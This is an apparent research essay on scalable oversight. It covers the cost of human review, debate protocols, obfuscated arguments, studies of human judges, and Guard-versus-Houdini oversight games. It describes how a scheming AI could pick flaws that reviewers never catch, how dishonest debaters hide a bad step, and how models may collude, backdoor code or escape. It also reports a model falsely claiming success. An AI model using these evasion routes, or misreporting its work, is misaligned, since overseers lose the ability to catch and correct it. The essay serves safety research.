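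Graders also help much less after training. Each of the 10,000 code changes the company has to review answers a different request, and nobody has spent $2,000 on a grader for any of those requests, so the company again has to budget per action.

### Costlier, but not fewer

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu made a forecast close to Shlegeris's conjecture in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They predicted that within about a year, AI companies would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. They based this on the price of compute. If an attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million and the model makes 64 attempts, one run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. Using a $100 task to save money would then risk wasting far more money on compute.

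Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it had a financial interest in the answer. The computing estimate may also be too high. A post on Redwood Research's blog guessed $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, although a reader thought that was too low by a factor of 10 or 100. If the true figure is $100, the Ferrari argument supports spending about $100 on each task.

The prices that Barber and Denain found only just reach the bottom of the forecast. *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a later discussion among the Mechanize employees Niederman, Yang and Erdil, is more awkward for the forecast. In it, Yang says that companies want cheaper training environments and buy "a very large quantity" of them because reinforcement learning is so sample-inefficient. Companies pay more per item for evals, the tests that researchers use to compare versions of a model, partly because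 researchers have little time and learn a lot from each result. Shlegeris's reasoning applies here to a different learner, the human researchers, who get the expensive judgments because they need only a few. Yang's account also goes against his company's interest, since a seller of high-quality training tasks would presumably rather report that everyone wants them.

A rough calculation gives a similar picture. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. If half of that went on tasks at $2,000 each, it would buy 250,000 of them, each with many graded attempts. Developers do pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a single task, so the prediction looks partly right about cost. It looks wrong so far about number. (Shlegeris was writing about early transformative models and made the prediction conditional on sample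 efficiency, so later models could still bear it out.)

There is little public evidence on the number of labels. Neither Barber and Denain nor Niederman and colleagues say how many human verdicts go into training a leading model, or how long people spend on each. In the experiments, Mallen and Belrose took their weak labels from a small model, Tan and colleagues used answers that a program could check, and Asghari and colleagues simulated their humans. None of them paid people to spend ten minutes on some labels and ten hours on others, and then trained models of several sizes on the results.

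## When more effort does not buy better judgement

The budget argument assumes that people who put more effort into judging an action reach a better verdict. The best support for this assumption is theoretical. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that two competing AIs can let a person check work of any length by judging a fixed number of its steps. A commenter under Shlegeris's post called doubly-efficient debate the purest case of the quantitative view.

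They treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The work is a computation of $T$ steps, and some of the steps are questions to the oracle, each of length $l$. Their main theorem for consistent human answers gives three costs:

$$\text{debaters: } O(T\log T) \qquad \text{judge: } O(l\log T) \qquad \text{human judgements: } O(1)$$

The $O$ means "grows no faster than, up to a constant factor". If the work goes from 1,000 steps to a million, the honest debater's bound rises about 2,000-fold and the judge's bound doubles. The number of human judgements stays the same.

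In this protocol, one AI writes out every step, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can find any mistake because all the steps are there, and pointing to a correct step doesn't help a dishonest critic. The protocol works even if the dishonest AI has unlimited computing power.

People don't always give the same answer, so there is a second theorem for noisy judgements. Suppose the AIs are reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and one of them predicts that three-quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If the other objects, the question goes to human raters, and the first AI wins if their answers come out close enough to three-quarters. The number of judgements now grows as $K^2$, where $K$ limits how much a small shift in people's answers can change the final result. For $K = 1$ that is still a constant, but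 with the numbers in the published protocol the constant is $192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100$, or about 20 million answers to one question. (These numbers serve a proof, and a version checked in Lean uses different ones, so nobody should budget with them.)

The theorems also require that debaters can predict human judgement accurately and that the argument is short enough to write out in steps people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same work, explains that an AI may reach its answer through shortcuts learned from an enormous amount of training data, and that the version people could follow may be far too long to produce. The natural fix is to write out only the disputed part.

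### One flaw in a million steps

Suppose one AI splits its claim into ten subclaims, a second AI, the critic, picks the one it thinks is false, and they do the same with that subclaim, for six rounds in total. The full argument would have a million final steps, but the first AI has written only 60 subclaims and the person judges a single step. This saves a lot of work if the critic knows where the flaw is.

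In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates they had run about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They reported that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both debaters know reaches a wrong conclusion, but in which neither can find the bad step. They call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that a quick test shows has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above $X$, choosing $X$ so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number.

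They also describe a recipe for ordinary questions. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process to support the subclaim.

Checking steps at random is little help. With one bad step in 1,000, a random check finds it 0.1% of the time. In the argument with a million end steps, the chance is one in a million. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that the argument is sound or has one bad step. After checking $n$ of the $N$ steps and finding nothing wrong, the judge should believe it is sound with probability

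$$P(\text{sound}) = \frac{1}{2 - n/N}$$

If each check takes a minute and reviewers cost $100 an hour, the bill looks like this:

| Steps checked | Cost | Chance the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,667 | 50.03% |
| 120,000 | $200,000 | 53% |
| 500,000 | $833,000 | 67% |
| 900,000 | $1,500,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | $1,667,000 | 100% |

The company with 10,000 code changes could spend its entire $200,000 on this one argument and be barely better informed. The dishonest debater could add two more levels with 20 more subclaims, which would raise the cost of a full check to $167 million. A person could still judge each step in a minute. Shlegeris's concession covers this case, since finding the flaw would cost more than the project's budget. Barnes and Christiano themselves called the problem an "important quantitative limitation".

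Obfuscation works because a single mistake invalidates the whole argument, not because of length alone. If an argument of the same size failed only when at least 10% of its steps were wrong, 50 random checks would find a bad step in 99.5% of the failed arguments, for about $83.

### Probabilities in place of a pointer

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol built around this difference. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each one. The prover then picks a subclaim to break down further and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low. A person judges only at the last level.

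If one subclaim in ten is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can assign each a 90% probability of being true. The prover is rewarded for finding errors in these probabilities but doesn't know where to look, so it gets almost no reward. The critic no longer has to find the flaw, and it doesn't need much more compute than the prover.

An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works and the claim is that a majority do, which gives $\rho = 4$. When a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, $\rho$ is 10. With $d$ levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff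 of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

At six levels this is 1 in 16,384 for $\rho = 4$ and 1 in 10 million for $\rho = 10$. The bound on the estimator's computing grows with the inverse square of this margin, so the fragile argument needs about 370,000 times as much. (The first version of the proof defined stability wrongly. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error.)

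Without stability, the protocol still doesn't reward lying, but it rejects some correct arguments. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Elizabeth Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscation. She noted that it excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that depends on every step, and said it doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they don't know how often real questions have stable arguments.

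The one attempt to train models this way went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on reading questions, and the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way training works. But the models had only a billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

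### Twenty minutes of research

Shlegeris's post called for evidence about how well people do this, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) supplies some. Participants judged an AI's answers to two-option questions in fields they didn't know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

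In the first study, 192 people spent about seven minutes on each of four questions, chatting with a model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have got by copying the AI. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both options, which had no significant effect on overall accuracy but helped on the questions the AI got wrong.

The second study paid for more effort. It gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, at $17.50 per question, and asked for about 20 minutes of online research on each. Half also received a list of things to look up, which the same AI had written.

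| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and research | 53 (approximately) | 74% |
| AI answer, research and AI guidance | 53 (approximately) | 73% |
| Research only | 10 | 73% |

The extra guidance made no significant difference. Research made people more confident in the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. On average they also gave the correct answer a higher probability after doing research, but this would happen even if they only became more confident in an AI that is right three times out of four. The 106 people received about $89,000 in basic pay for 5,088 verdicts. The AI's own answers were slightly more accurate than those verdicts and cost almost nothing.

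Later participants got a $15 bonus for each correct answer and were allowed to go over 20 minutes, but few did. The study also didn't assign different amounts of time at random, so nobody has shown what ten hours would have done. One result is encouraging for Shlegeris. Of the ten participants who never saw the AI's answer, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 others. These two were picked out after the results were in, but their scores suggest that the questions were answerable and that money might do more if spent on finding good judges and keeping the AI's answer from them.

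Barnes wants future experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to test whether a method gets the right answer very reliably. Studies that look for a small but significant advantage need many examples, she points out, so experimenters have a limited budget for each example, much as overseers do for each action, and have to keep each one shallow.

### Paying for a second expert

The freelancers' questions had known answers, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers as its standard. These researchers compared pairs of research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The team kept only labels with "strong" confidence, yet still estimated that a human researcher would agree with the labels on only 77% of the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60%.

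Labels like these are expensive. If each pair took three researchers an hour apiece at $200 an hour, labelling 92 pairs would cost about $55,000, not counting the pairs the team discarded. Whether more money would help depends on why the experts disagree.

Suppose that two experts pick the same proposal 77% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If each is right with probability $a$, then

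$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.77 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; a \approx 0.87$$

A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 95% of the time, and of five about 98%. In this case better labels are for sale. But if the whole field shares a mistaken view that decides 20% of the pairs, no number of experts will get past 80%, and the extra votes will only make the labels look more certain. The agreement rate can't tell these cases apart. Someone would have to carry out both proposals and see which taught them more, which is a much more expensive label. (A commenter under *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion in the first place.)

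### The mistakes that get through

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) that shared error of this kind could mislead people about whether an AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. They worry about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future model. They give four reasons why an AI's research mistakes may be harder for reviewers to catch than a person's.

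Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an AI makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers notice 90. Once training eliminates those, the same careful reviewers will catch none of the remaining ten. AI mistakes may also look unfamiliar. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Errors also tend to be correlated across agents with the same weights and training data. If ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if they are independent, but could be 10% if they rest on one shared assumption. Finally, solutions for superintelligent systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

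Only the last of these makes the answer impossible to get at any price, and it concerns systems far beyond the early transformative models that Shlegeris had in mind. The other three are matters of degree. A developer could keep some expensive reviews out of training, teach reviewers what odd mistakes look like, or pay for studies that don't share an assumption. These measures all take money, but spending more on the usual review wouldn't achieve them. Bowkis and colleagues add that scientists normally correct bad judgements by trying things and seeing what fails, which is dangerous when the failure is the release of a misaligned AI.

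Ryan Greenblatt observed in April 2026 that the apparent quality of AI outputs improves faster than their actual quality. If so, reviewers need more effort with each new model to learn as much as a quick look used to tell them. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They think many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

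### A gap instead of a budget

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, leave cost out and measure how much more capable the AI is than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini", and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in 11. General ability doesn't translate equally into skill at every game, so they fitted a separate curve relating the two for each role.

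They then calculated how well nested oversight would work, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of stages, the success rates were:

| Game | Houdini's aim | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Stay hidden among villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Slip a hidden fault into a program | 10.0% |
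| Wargames | Escape from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best partly because a judge can do fairly well by guessing between two sides. Stronger judges did better while stronger debaters didn't, which is promising, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that the stronger judges may have done better because they knew more of the answers. In the code game, more capable models were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but they weren't better at hiding one.

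These rates would be alarming for a real safety system, but they come from particular games with a fixed procedure. The Guard could not spend ten hours on a program, run more tests or hire help. Engels and colleagues also say that many of the backdoors were obvious to humans. Their curves show what happens as the gap widens at roughly constant effort, while Shlegeris's frontier is for rising effort at a constant gap. A developer would need to know both effects, and in particular how much extra spending makes up for another 100 points of gap.

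### When the AI chooses the flaw

All of these curves average over some set of actions. An average is a reasonable guide when mistakes turn up for reasons unrelated to the review, but a scheming AI would choose its mistakes with the review in mind. Let $q(s, x)$ be the chance that reviewers who spend $s$ on an action catch a flaw of kind $x$. Ordinary errors and a well-informed schemer give two different measures of quality:

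$$\text{average: } \mathbb{E}_x[q(s,x)] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \min_x q(s,x)$$

If reviewers catch 99 kinds of flaw 99% of the time and never catch the hundredth, their average catch rate is about 98%. A schemer that knows this uses the hundredth kind and always gets through. Doubling the budget might raise the average to 99% without helping reviewers catch the hundredth kind.

The curve also becomes harder to measure, because a schemer that recognises a test can behave well in it. Developers can partly address this by having people or other models plant the worst flaws they can devise, then counting how many the reviewers find. This gives a better estimate of the worst case, as long as the planted flaws are as good as the schemer's. The debate theorems are attractive for the same reason, since they hold against any strategy a dishonest debater might use. But they require the other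 debater to be honest, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might collude to deceive the judge.

Shlegeris's premise could hold even here. If the company spent its whole budget reviewing the one sabotaged change, it might well find the sabotage, but the AI would have picked a change that looked like the other 9,999, so the company would not know which one to review.
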